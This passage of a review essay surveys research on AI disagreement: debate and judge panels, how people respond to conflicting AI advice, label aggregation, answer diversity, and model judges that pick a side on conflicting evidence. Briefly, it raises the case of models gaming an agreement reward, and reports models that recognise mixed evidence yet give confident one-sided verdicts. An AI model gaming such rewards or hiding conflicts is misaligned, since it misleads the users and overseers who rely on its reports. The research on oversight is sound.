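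Disagreement Resolution has not yet been used in training. If developers rewarded models for reaching agreement, the models could most easily earn the reward by agreeing on anything the judge would accept. A separate critic, rewarded only for finding mistakes in the agreed answer, would restore some of the opposition. It could also examine questions the advisers agreed on from the start.

### People and models as judges

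Most of these experiments used models as judges, although debate is meant to help people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of judge, with 507 people and more than 75,000 judgments by models. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten subjects in science and technology. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded early research and then lost interest. Each judge picked a statement, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

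Of the 92 people who judged a debate in the main test, 38 (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right after it. Nineteen switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. Most of the improvement came from people who began with a false belief about the general subject, for example, that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%.

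In the consultancy test, 80 people questioned a single model that defended one of the statements. Their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the final score of 57.6% is modest. With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten points, so the result could still be no better than a coin toss. The difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. The statements tested knowledge of facts, so the results may not apply to problems that need long chains of reasoning.

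The effect of debate varied among model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models already knew most of the facts, so debate could add little, while the smallest ones couldn't evaluate the arguments. If so, a model's performance as a judge is a poor guide to how much debate would help a person.

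### Several judges

Because a single judge might be fooled, using several may be safer. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote or giving more weight to people who judge well. Carro and colleagues compared voting with discussion. For the model panels, they used three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed each to start with either a true or a false belief about the general subject. Two copies had one belief and the third had the other.

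| Accuracy at the end | People | Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.5% | 53.8% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 65.3% | 55.3% |
| Discussion, then separate answers | 62.2% | 50.0% |
| Discussion that had to end in consensus | not tested | 44.0% |

Weighted voting did best for people, but only by a small margin. After the experiment, the researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. Weighted voting produced the right answer in 47 groups (65%), compared with 45 (62.5%) for a simple majority. Most of the improvement came from reading the debate. Before reading it, the same groups would have been right 46% of the time with weighted voting and 43% with a simple majority. The 127 people who discussed the debate with one another were right 63% of the time before they talked and 62% afterwards.

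Requiring the model judges to reach consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0%. The loss came from panels in which most judges had started with the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. None of the other methods significantly improved on its starting accuracy, but all of them were significantly more accurate than forced consensus.

Pressure from the majority explains some of what happened in the discussions. A judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time when the panel was free to disagree and 54% when it had to agree. Without a consensus rule, minority judges gave up right answers more often (26%) than they corrected wrong ones (18%). Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. With seven such judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the study can't show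 whether the variety of models caused the gain.

Increasing the number of judges from three to seven copies of the same model didn't significantly improve any of the methods, as one would expect if the copies make the same mistakes.

### Why agreement helped advisers and hurt judges

Converging helped the advisers that Jiang and colleagues studied but not the judges that Carro and colleagues studied. The advisers had each worked through a question and reached different answers, so each could find a particular step in the other's reasoning to check. The judges had all read the same debate, and they disagreed largely because the researchers had given them different beliefs. Discussion brought no new evidence about which belief was true and mainly showed each judge how many others disagreed with it.

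The alternatives also differed. Agreement between advisers replaced the decision of a judge who did no better than chance, whereas consensus among judges replaced a vote that already used all their opinions. Consensus also let one judge's mistake influence the others before their opinions were counted.

Advisers don't always gain from agreeing, either, and those that can't recognise the right answer have no better reason to converge than judges do. On the hardest set of questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 led each other into so many mistakes that the judges were right only 38% of the time, compared with 57% when the judges read the two reports separately.

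A designer can use both findings by letting the advisers look for the crux and keeping the judges apart. Each judge would read the advisers' first answers and their discussion, then vote without seeing the other judges' verdicts. Neither team tested the two steps together.

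## How people respond when an AI system shows them disagreement

The people who judged the debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment had agreed to read three rounds of argument. But someone who asks a chatbot a question usually just wants an answer, and may ignore any disagreement the chatbot shows.

Showing disagreement is meant to make people follow wrong answers less often, but it can also make them follow right answers less often. Whether their decisions improve depends on how often the system is right. Suppose it is right with probability a, and the display lowers the rate at which people follow its wrong answers by w and its right answers by r. On a yes-or-no question, people's accuracy changes by

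(1 − a) × w − a × r

If the system is right 75% of the time, showing disagreement improves decisions only if it reduces reliance on wrong answers by more than three times as much as it reduces reliance on right ones. A general loss of trust would reduce both equally and make decisions worse.

### Second opinions

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked 428 people to label 20 film reviews as positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's verdict on each review, and some also saw another person's verdict. Those who saw the second opinion followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Their accuracy did not change significantly, and they took longer when the second opinion often contradicted the AI. In a further experiment with 516 people, it made no difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI model.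 Two of the four groups with second opinions were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the AI's verdict.

Lu and colleagues then let people request a second opinion, but only about a third did. In one group, 31 people requested opinions that usually agreed with the AI. They followed the AI's wrong verdicts 47% of the time, compared with 61% for similar people who had no such option, and were not significantly less likely to follow its right verdicts. This is promising, but the group was small, its members had chosen to ask, and their four-point gain in accuracy could be due to chance.

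Most of these participants can't have read the reviews properly. Each review had at least 280 words, yet half the people in the first experiment finished the whole task within 176 seconds, which would require reading about 1,900 words a minute. The results therefore show how people use a second verdict when they have barely looked at the evidence, and many people may use chatbots in the same way.

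### Answers that express uncertainty

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Some also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of uncertainty.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
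|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| Plain AI answers | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| Half began "I'm not sure, but…" or similar | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| Half began "There is uncertainty, but…" or similar | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |

Only the first-person wording raised overall accuracy significantly. Unlike the impersonal wording, it also lowered people's average willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. People without the AI were the most accurate, probably because they searched the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people who saw plain AI answers.

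The researchers added the expressions of uncertainty at random, so these gave no information about which answers were wrong. The expressions still helped because this AI was wrong half the time, and almost any reason to doubt it was useful. With the impersonal wording, people's accuracy rose from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong and fell from 94.8% to 83.1% when it was right. People also spent longer on the question, 2.23 minutes instead of 1.84. If they reacted the same way to a system that was right 80% of the time, random expressions of uncertainty would lower their accuracy by about six points.

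### Several AI systems side by side

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 260 people to make 50 predictions each about a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. People answered alone, then again after seeing predictions and reasons from one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. Three advisers led to more accurate final answers than one on income (73.7% against 70.6%) and on dating, but not on reoffending. Five were not significantly better than one on any task. In a follow-up with 88 people, giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone did not change people's accuracy or how much they relied on the advisers.

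When the three advisers split 2–1, people were less likely to give up a right answer, but also less likely to correct a wrong one.

| | Switched to the majority's right answer: unanimous → split | Kept their own right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous → split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% → 46% | 21% → 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% → 31% | 42% → 75% |
| Dating | 59% → 37% | 32% → 65% |

People who had initially disagreed with the majority ended up right 53–57% of the time after unanimous advice and 47–51% after split advice. The advisers probably split on harder cases, which would explain some of the difference.

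When one of five advisers dissented, people still improved on their first answers in all three tasks. After a 3–2 split, they did not improve on any task, despite having read five explanations. Some participants said that disagreement confused them.

The advisers in that study were small statistical programs, while *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players working with agents built on language models. Each team gave an answer, saw answers from two agents with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two agents' answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. No team saw only one agent, so it is unclear how much the second one added.

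Teams used disagreement partly to confirm what they already thought. When both agents gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the agents disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one agent was right. If one agent repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

But the teams improved with practice. As they saw which agents had been right before, they went from choosing the right agent in 27% of disagreements to 75%. They also learned from explanations they could check. In one case, one agent agreed with the players with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players chose the second answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited the wording of the question.

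### When the display shows agreement

A display that shows when an AI system's judgments conflict also shows when they agree, and people can find that agreement more persuasive than they should. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 judged each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Everyone saw the combined judgment, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined judgment was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate judgments agreed.

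When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them made people follow correct advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) but overrule wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). When the separate verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. People overruled wrong advice 46.7% of the time when they saw the conflict and 46.2% when they didn't.

Overall accuracy rose by 2.2 points, which could be chance. Even a real gain would not mean that people had become better at spotting errors. The AI was more accurate than the four groups in the experiment, which scored between 62% and 67%, so following it more often would have raised their scores. If the AI were less accurate than its users, the same display would lower their accuracy.

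Participants received no feedback and no explanation of what a conflict meant, so they had little reason to treat it as a warning. In real systems, though, agreement usually carries some information. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, but have not tested this. The persuasive effect of agreement may also depend on the setting, since Lu and colleagues found that people did not trust the AI more when a second opinion agreed with it.

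People's attitudes can depend on whether they see one AI system persuade another. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people talked with an AI that tried to change their attitudes to eating habits. Their attitudes changed more when a second AI in the conversation gave in than when it held out. When it held out, they changed less than when there was no second AI. Showing users a transcript in which models come to agree could therefore make users more confident in the conclusion, even if the models were only conforming.

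### Arguments for both sides

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared showing people a one-sided explanation of whether a claim was true with showing them arguments for and against the claim. When the one-sided explanation was wrong, people were significantly more accurate if they saw both arguments. When it was right, seeing both lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73%, because the model could also produce a convincing argument for the wrong side. Seeing both sides was not significantly better than reading retrieved source passages. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), arguments against a model's verdict also reduced people's over-reliance on it when they tried to spot deceptive reviews.

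Showing people an alternative answer doesn't always make them sceptical. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people a model's top two answers to 122 questions the model was unsure about. Accuracy rose on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly but did not improve meaningfully on the other 76, where people adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

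People can easily keep the view they prefer on matters of opinion. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot. Of those whose chatbot was balanced, 31% changed their opinion, compared with 33% of those whose chatbot reinforced their opinion and 59% of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them. The study can't show which group reasoned better, since changing one's mind is not always an improvement.

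### Clinicians

Studies of clinicians mostly examine disagreement between a doctor and one AI answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, and their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of these cases, and were right 96% of the time when they accepted it and 32% of the time when they rejected it. Professors accepted it less often (66%) than senior residents (84%). Across all the assessments, seeing the AI's answer led clinicians to correct 384 errors and make 46 new ones.

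Deferring to this AI worked because it was very accurate. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that clinicians often couldn't tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and did substantially worse when the AI was wrong.

*A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), from the Swedish medical university Karolinska Institutet, proposes showing clinicians the disagreement between models. Its system, MEDLEY, would first show the most common diagnosis and a measure of uncertainty, with minority diagnoses available on request. In a demonstration on invented cases, one model out of more than 30 flagged a genetic condition that all the others missed. The researchers have not yet tested MEDLEY with clinicians, who would benefit from a minority diagnosis only if they asked to see it. Most participants in Lu and colleagues'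 experiment never asked for a second opinion.

### Comparing the formats

These experiments used different tasks, so they give only a rough guide to whether an AI system should show disagreement as a probability, a vote count, a minority report or a question to the user.

A probability is quick to read and doesn't require the user to judge an argument. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped people rely on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But the probabilities have to be calibrated and comparable between models. Gor and colleagues' quiz teams were right only 52% of the time when they chose an answer based on confidence scores. Even when scores are calibrated, about 30% of the answers rated 70% will be wrong, and the scores don't show which ones.

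People who see a vote count may treat a unanimous vote as proof, and they get little help from a near-even split. A designer who knows how often past 5–0 and 3–2 votes were right can show those accuracy rates instead.

A minority report is most useful when it points to something the user can check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), one participant asked ChatGPT whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first said the car came out in 2008, then said 2006. The participant noticed the inconsistency, checked the facts over three more exchanges and reached the right answer. Users who can't assess the arguments may choose the more reassuring one.

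Asking the user a question makes the most sense when the answer depends on something only the user knows, such as a symptom or a preference. There is less evidence about this format. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered smaller parts of a problem without seeing the model's answers did not show the same sign of over-reliance as people who saw its top two answers. However, those questions gave people part of the work to do and did not ask what they wanted.

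### What short experiments can't show

Most of these participants used an unfamiliar system once, on questions that didn't affect their lives. Regular users might learn which warnings matter, as the quiz players learned which agents to trust. Or they might stop reading the warnings, especially if the system showed every dissent. Trust may also change suddenly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make mistakes, even though it performed as well as expected overall.

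Yes-or-no tasks don't show how people would use conflicting research reports or plans, which they might combine instead of choosing one. The biggest gap is in evidence from clinicians who use several language models with real patients for months. A hospital could begin to fill this gap by showing a random half of its doctors the diagnoses that only a minority of the models give, then comparing both groups' decisions with the diagnoses that later tests confirm.

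## What current AI systems and their makers do with conflicting views

Much disagreement is lost before a model is trained. Developers often ask several people to label each training example, such as whether a post is hateful, and then keep only the majority's label. A model trained on those labels has no information about where the labelers disagreed.

### How training data loses disagreement

Fazelpour and Fleisher use the term perspectival homogenization for cases where some part of a system's design, evaluation or alignment excludes or weakens disagreement that is relevant to the task. Suppose ten people rate how offensive a phrase is on a scale from 1 to 9. Two of them know it as a slur and give it a 9, while the other eight give it a 1. A majority vote discards the two 9s. The average is 2.6, which suggests a mildly rude phrase, although nobody rated it that way. Developers can also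 lose the disagreement earlier, by recruiting only people who have never heard the phrase, or later, by publishing the data without the individual ratings.

They give four reasons why keeping such disagreement can make a system more accurate. First, people with different backgrounds know different things, so they are less likely to share mistakes, and they exchange more information when they expect others to see a problem differently. Second, according to standpoint theory, from feminist philosophy, people who have experienced and resisted a form of oppression together often recognise it better than outsiders do. Third, open disagreement pushes each side to find evidence and check the other side's arguments. Fourth, disagreement is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable a judgement is. If labellers split over a certain kind of post, a developer should be less confident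 that a model trained on their labels handles it well.

Standpoint theory doesn't imply that every member of a marginalised group is an expert on its problems. Fazelpour and Fleisher think developers who simply recruit more people from a group may learn little and wrongly believe they have included everyone. They suggest working with community leaders and advocacy groups instead.

Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement can matter on factual questions as well as subjective ones, although many researchers assume that on factual questions it is noise. In one of their examples, an evaluator notices that an AI system's output creates a privacy risk because someone could combine it with another dataset. Whether someone could do this is a factual question, but evaluators who don't know about the other dataset will outvote the one who does. Doctors who label clinical data can disagree for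 similar reasons.

The case for keeping labellers' disagreement is stronger than the case for Fazelpour and Fleisher's proposal that labellers discuss their differences instead of working alone. They draw on research about human groups, but in the experiments with language models, discussion often removed the dissent it was supposed to use. Fazelpour and Fleisher also recommend asking labellers for their reasons, which a developer can do before any discussion starts.

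### When dissent is only a mistake

Some disagreement is simply error, and Fazelpour and Fleisher accept that not every minority view deserves to survive. Suppose five people each give the right yes-or-no label 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 41% of the examples, and the majority will be right on 98% of those. A developer who treated every disagreement as a difference in perspective would, in this case, mostly be preserving mistakes.

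Disagreements caused by slips tend to disappear when people look again, while real differences of view should last. *Cherry-pick Override* cites Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski, who found in 2019 that people's disagreements about whether one sentence implies another persisted as more people gave ratings and as the context changed. A developer can also check whether the same people keep dissenting on the same kind of example, and whether their reasons hold up. A developer who has kept only the majority's label can't make these checks.

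### How few of the valid answers models give

After training, models also give a narrower range of answers, even when many are correct. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026), Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar define epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning a model gives its users. When they asked models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, they got only Euclid's proof, although at least 200 proofs exist. When they asked 100 times for a text about a famous physicist, the models named about 6% of the physicists on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein.

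Across the professions tested, all ten models together named only 2–24% of the people on each profession's list. Those percentages depend on the length of the list, since ten stories can feature at most ten chemists. Ten answers to the same prompt contained only 1.9 to 4 different valid names on average, which is a better sign of narrowness. Raising the temperature barely changed this.

The models named more people when asked for alternatives. With ten answers per prompt, follow-up requests for someone else added a median of 83 names across all the prompts, and asking for several people at once added 51. So the models could give more answers than they usually did. But pushing models for variety can also produce errors, and 71% of the names from one model, Qwen 2.5, were invalid.

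Two proofs of the same theorem don't conflict, so a model that always gives Euclid's proof isn't leaving out a disagreement. The lack of variety matters to a student who would learn from a second method, and perhaps to a society in which millions of people get the same example. Someone who needs one correct proof loses nothing, and Kirsten and colleagues agree that a standard answer is often the right one to give.

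Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the variety of factual claims instead. They collected 1.7 million responses from 27 models on 155 topics, split them into about 70 million claims and grouped the claims by meaning. If pᵢ is the share of claims in group i, the diversity is

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This gives an effective number of different claims. Four equally common claims count as 4, but if one makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, they count as about 2.6.

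Models became substantially more diverse by this measure between late 2022 and 2025, which is good news for people who fear that AI will narrow what people know. Every system was still less diverse than the first 40 pages of a Google search. Letting models consult web pages increased their diversity, but larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. On topics tied to a particular country, what the models had learned in training matched English Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language. The formula counts false claims as much as true ones, so a model with a higher score doesn't always leave readers better informed.

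### Model judges that pick a side

Haoran Xu's *Cherry-pick Override* tested more directly whether models report conflicts in the evidence they are given. It used 285 claims from a fact-checking dataset and the evidence that human annotators had collected for them. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The instructions described the "conflicting" verdict in detail, gave three examples of it and told the models not to reduce mixed evidence to one side.

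A panel of three models deciding by majority vote still picked a side on 28 (18.7%) of the 150 claims that the dataset labelled as conflicting. One of the 28 was the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

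Xu could examine all three votes in 27 of these cases. In 14, all three judges picked the same side. In the other 13, one judge declined to pick a side and the other two outvoted it. A simple majority vote on a single question is enough to cause this loss, whereas the discursive dilemma requires linked claims.

An obvious remedy is to report a conflict whenever any judge does.

| | Majority vote | "Conflicting" if any judge says so |
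|---|---|---|
| Picked a side on conflicting claims | 18.7% | 10.0% |
| Reported the conflict on those claims | 77.3% | 89.3% |
| Gave the right verdict on clear-cut claims | 78% | 67% |

Whether the second rule is better depends on how common conflicting evidence is. Suppose a fact-checking service receives 1,000 claims, 100 with conflicting evidence and 900 clear-cut. The second rule would report 12 more of the conflicts but get 99 more of the clear-cut claims wrong. It would produce more right verdicts only if more than about 48% of claims had conflicting evidence. Over half of the claims in Xu's sample did, but the share is probably much lower in what most services receive. A third option is to keep the majority's verdict and add that one judge found the evidence mixed. That would have warned readers in the 13 cases with a dissent but not in the 14 without one.

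The models often picked a side even when they could identify the conflict. Xu tested four newer models individually, and they picked a side on 21–48% of the claims with conflicting evidence. In a separate conversation, Xu then asked whether there was material evidence both for and against the claim. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. On clear-cut claims that they had judged correctly, the rates were only 8% and 12%. The other two models failed Xu's check that the question worked as intended, so their results are largely uninformative.

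When asked to list the evidence on each side before giving its verdict, GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims but wrongly reported a conflict on 11 more of the 100 clear-cut ones. Clear instructions mattered more than this step. When Xu gave only a brief description of each verdict, the four models picked a side on 59–64% of the conflicting claims. Designers who want a system to report conflicts should therefore tell it to do so and define what counts as a conflict.

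Models failed to report insufficient evidence about as often as they failed to report conflicting evidence, so the problem isn't specific to conflict. This may be because ordinary training and evaluation reward a lucky guess over an admission of uncertainty, an explanation that Xu mentions but the study did not test.

All these rates depend on the dataset's labels, which people may not agree with. Two reviewers independently read 20 of the claims. One marked three as real conflicts and the other marked two, but none of their choices overlapped. In a separate reading, Xu's team judged nine of the 20 too vague to be definitely true or false, often because they gave no date. So a model that picked a side may sometimes have read the evidence sensibly, and some apparent conflicts might disappear if the claims were clearer.

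### Presenting the range of reasonable answers

In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed that a model could present the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. They called this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions the public finds acceptable. They distinguished such a model from one that answers from whatever perspective the user chooses, and from one whose answers vary in the same proportions as a population's opinions.

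A user might ask whether a school should group pupils by ability. An Overton-pluralist model would explain the main positions in a single answer. If 60% of parents favoured grouping, a model that matched public opinion would answer yes 60% of the time and no otherwise. Its answers across all users would reflect the disagreement, but each user would see only one position.

Somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest balancing views that are equally well justified. Where there is a justified consensus, they suggest presenting views in proportion to their support, since equal space would make outlying views seem better supported than they are. This is sensible, but it requires a model that can assess how well justified each view is.

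In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) lets the people who disagree judge whether an answer is fair. On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. Suppose one answer is approved by 80% of one side and 50% of the other, while a second is approved by 65% of each. The average of the two sides' approval rates is the same for both answers, but only the second treats the sides equally. The rule is much less suitable for settled facts, because if one side rejects a well-established finding, a model could get equal approval by making the finding sound doubtful.

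The 2025 and 2026 measurements test only part of Sorensen's proposal. Kirsten and colleagues counted valid answers, and Wright and colleagues counted distinct claims, but neither group asked people on opposing sides whether an answer treated them fairly. Stray has described a project to build evaluations of political neutrality, which could provide that test.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

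OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values, listed in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. A model that concealed a serious conflict in the evidence would fall short of both values.

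Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new spec with the previous version and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Under the spec, the model should cover the different readings of an ambiguous request if it can. When it thinks a person is making a mistake, it should say so but leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases.

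An earlier version, from February 2025, was more specific about contested questions. OpenAI presented it as a commitment to intellectual freedom and asked models to describe the significant views fairly, without pushing an agenda, and to explain how much support each has so that fringe opinions don't look more common than they are. But OpenAI wanted models to answer some moral questions plainly, such as whether slavery is wrong.

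It also ranked the possible outcomes when a model is unsure, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. If the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4, the model should hedge when it thinks its answer has a 50% to 75% chance of being right, and answer plainly above that. A 4–3 verdict from Shu's panel, which was right about 65% of the time, would then call for hedging.

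Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution published in January 2026. Under this constitution, Claude should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like the answer. It should also express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's values as rules of action and Anthropic's constitution as an attempt to shape character.

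The companies largely agree that their systems should present several views where informed people disagree, give one answer where the evidence is clear, and be honest about uncertainty in both cases. It is sometimes hard to tell which kind of question a user has asked. Abortion and the shape of the Earth are easy to classify, but whether a new drug works may be contested one year and settled the next.

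Both documents describe what the companies want their models to do. OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully meet the updated Spec, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), citing Reuters. In Xu's experiment, which gives some idea of the gap, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each picked a side on about 30% of the conflicting claims, despite instructions to report the conflict. That was a fact-checking task with four fixed verdicts, so the models might do better in conversation, where they can explain a conflict in a sentence.

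### Products that compare several models

Some companies offer features that show users where models disagree. In February 2026, the AI search company Perplexity introduced Model Council, which sends a question to three models. Another model then combines their answers into one and points out where they agree and differ. Microsoft's feature of the same name works similarly, but it uses two agents and keeps their full reports.

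These products show how models differ to people who would never think of asking three chatbots the same question. They also keep the first answers independent, because the models don't discuss the question before the comparison. The companies' descriptions of the features don't establish whether users make better decisions as a result. A good test would compare the decisions of people who see the combined answer with those of people who see only the best single model's answer, on questions whose correct answers later become known.

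The model that writes the comparison might understate a conflict between the reports in its combined answer, since Xu's results suggest that a model can recognise two-sided evidence and still give a one-sided verdict. A user can detect this only by reading the original answers, if the product keeps them.

MEDLEY, the Karolinska Institutet proposal for medicine, would preserve more of the disagreement by letting doctors open a list of minority diagnoses. In its demonstration, one model caught a condition that the others missed, but the demonstration doesn't show how many false leads the list would include. If each of 30 models independently suggested a mistaken rare diagnosis for 3% of patients, about 60% of patients would have at least one such mistake on their list. Before using the list to order tests, a hospital would need to know how often a diagnosis from only one model turned out to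 be right.
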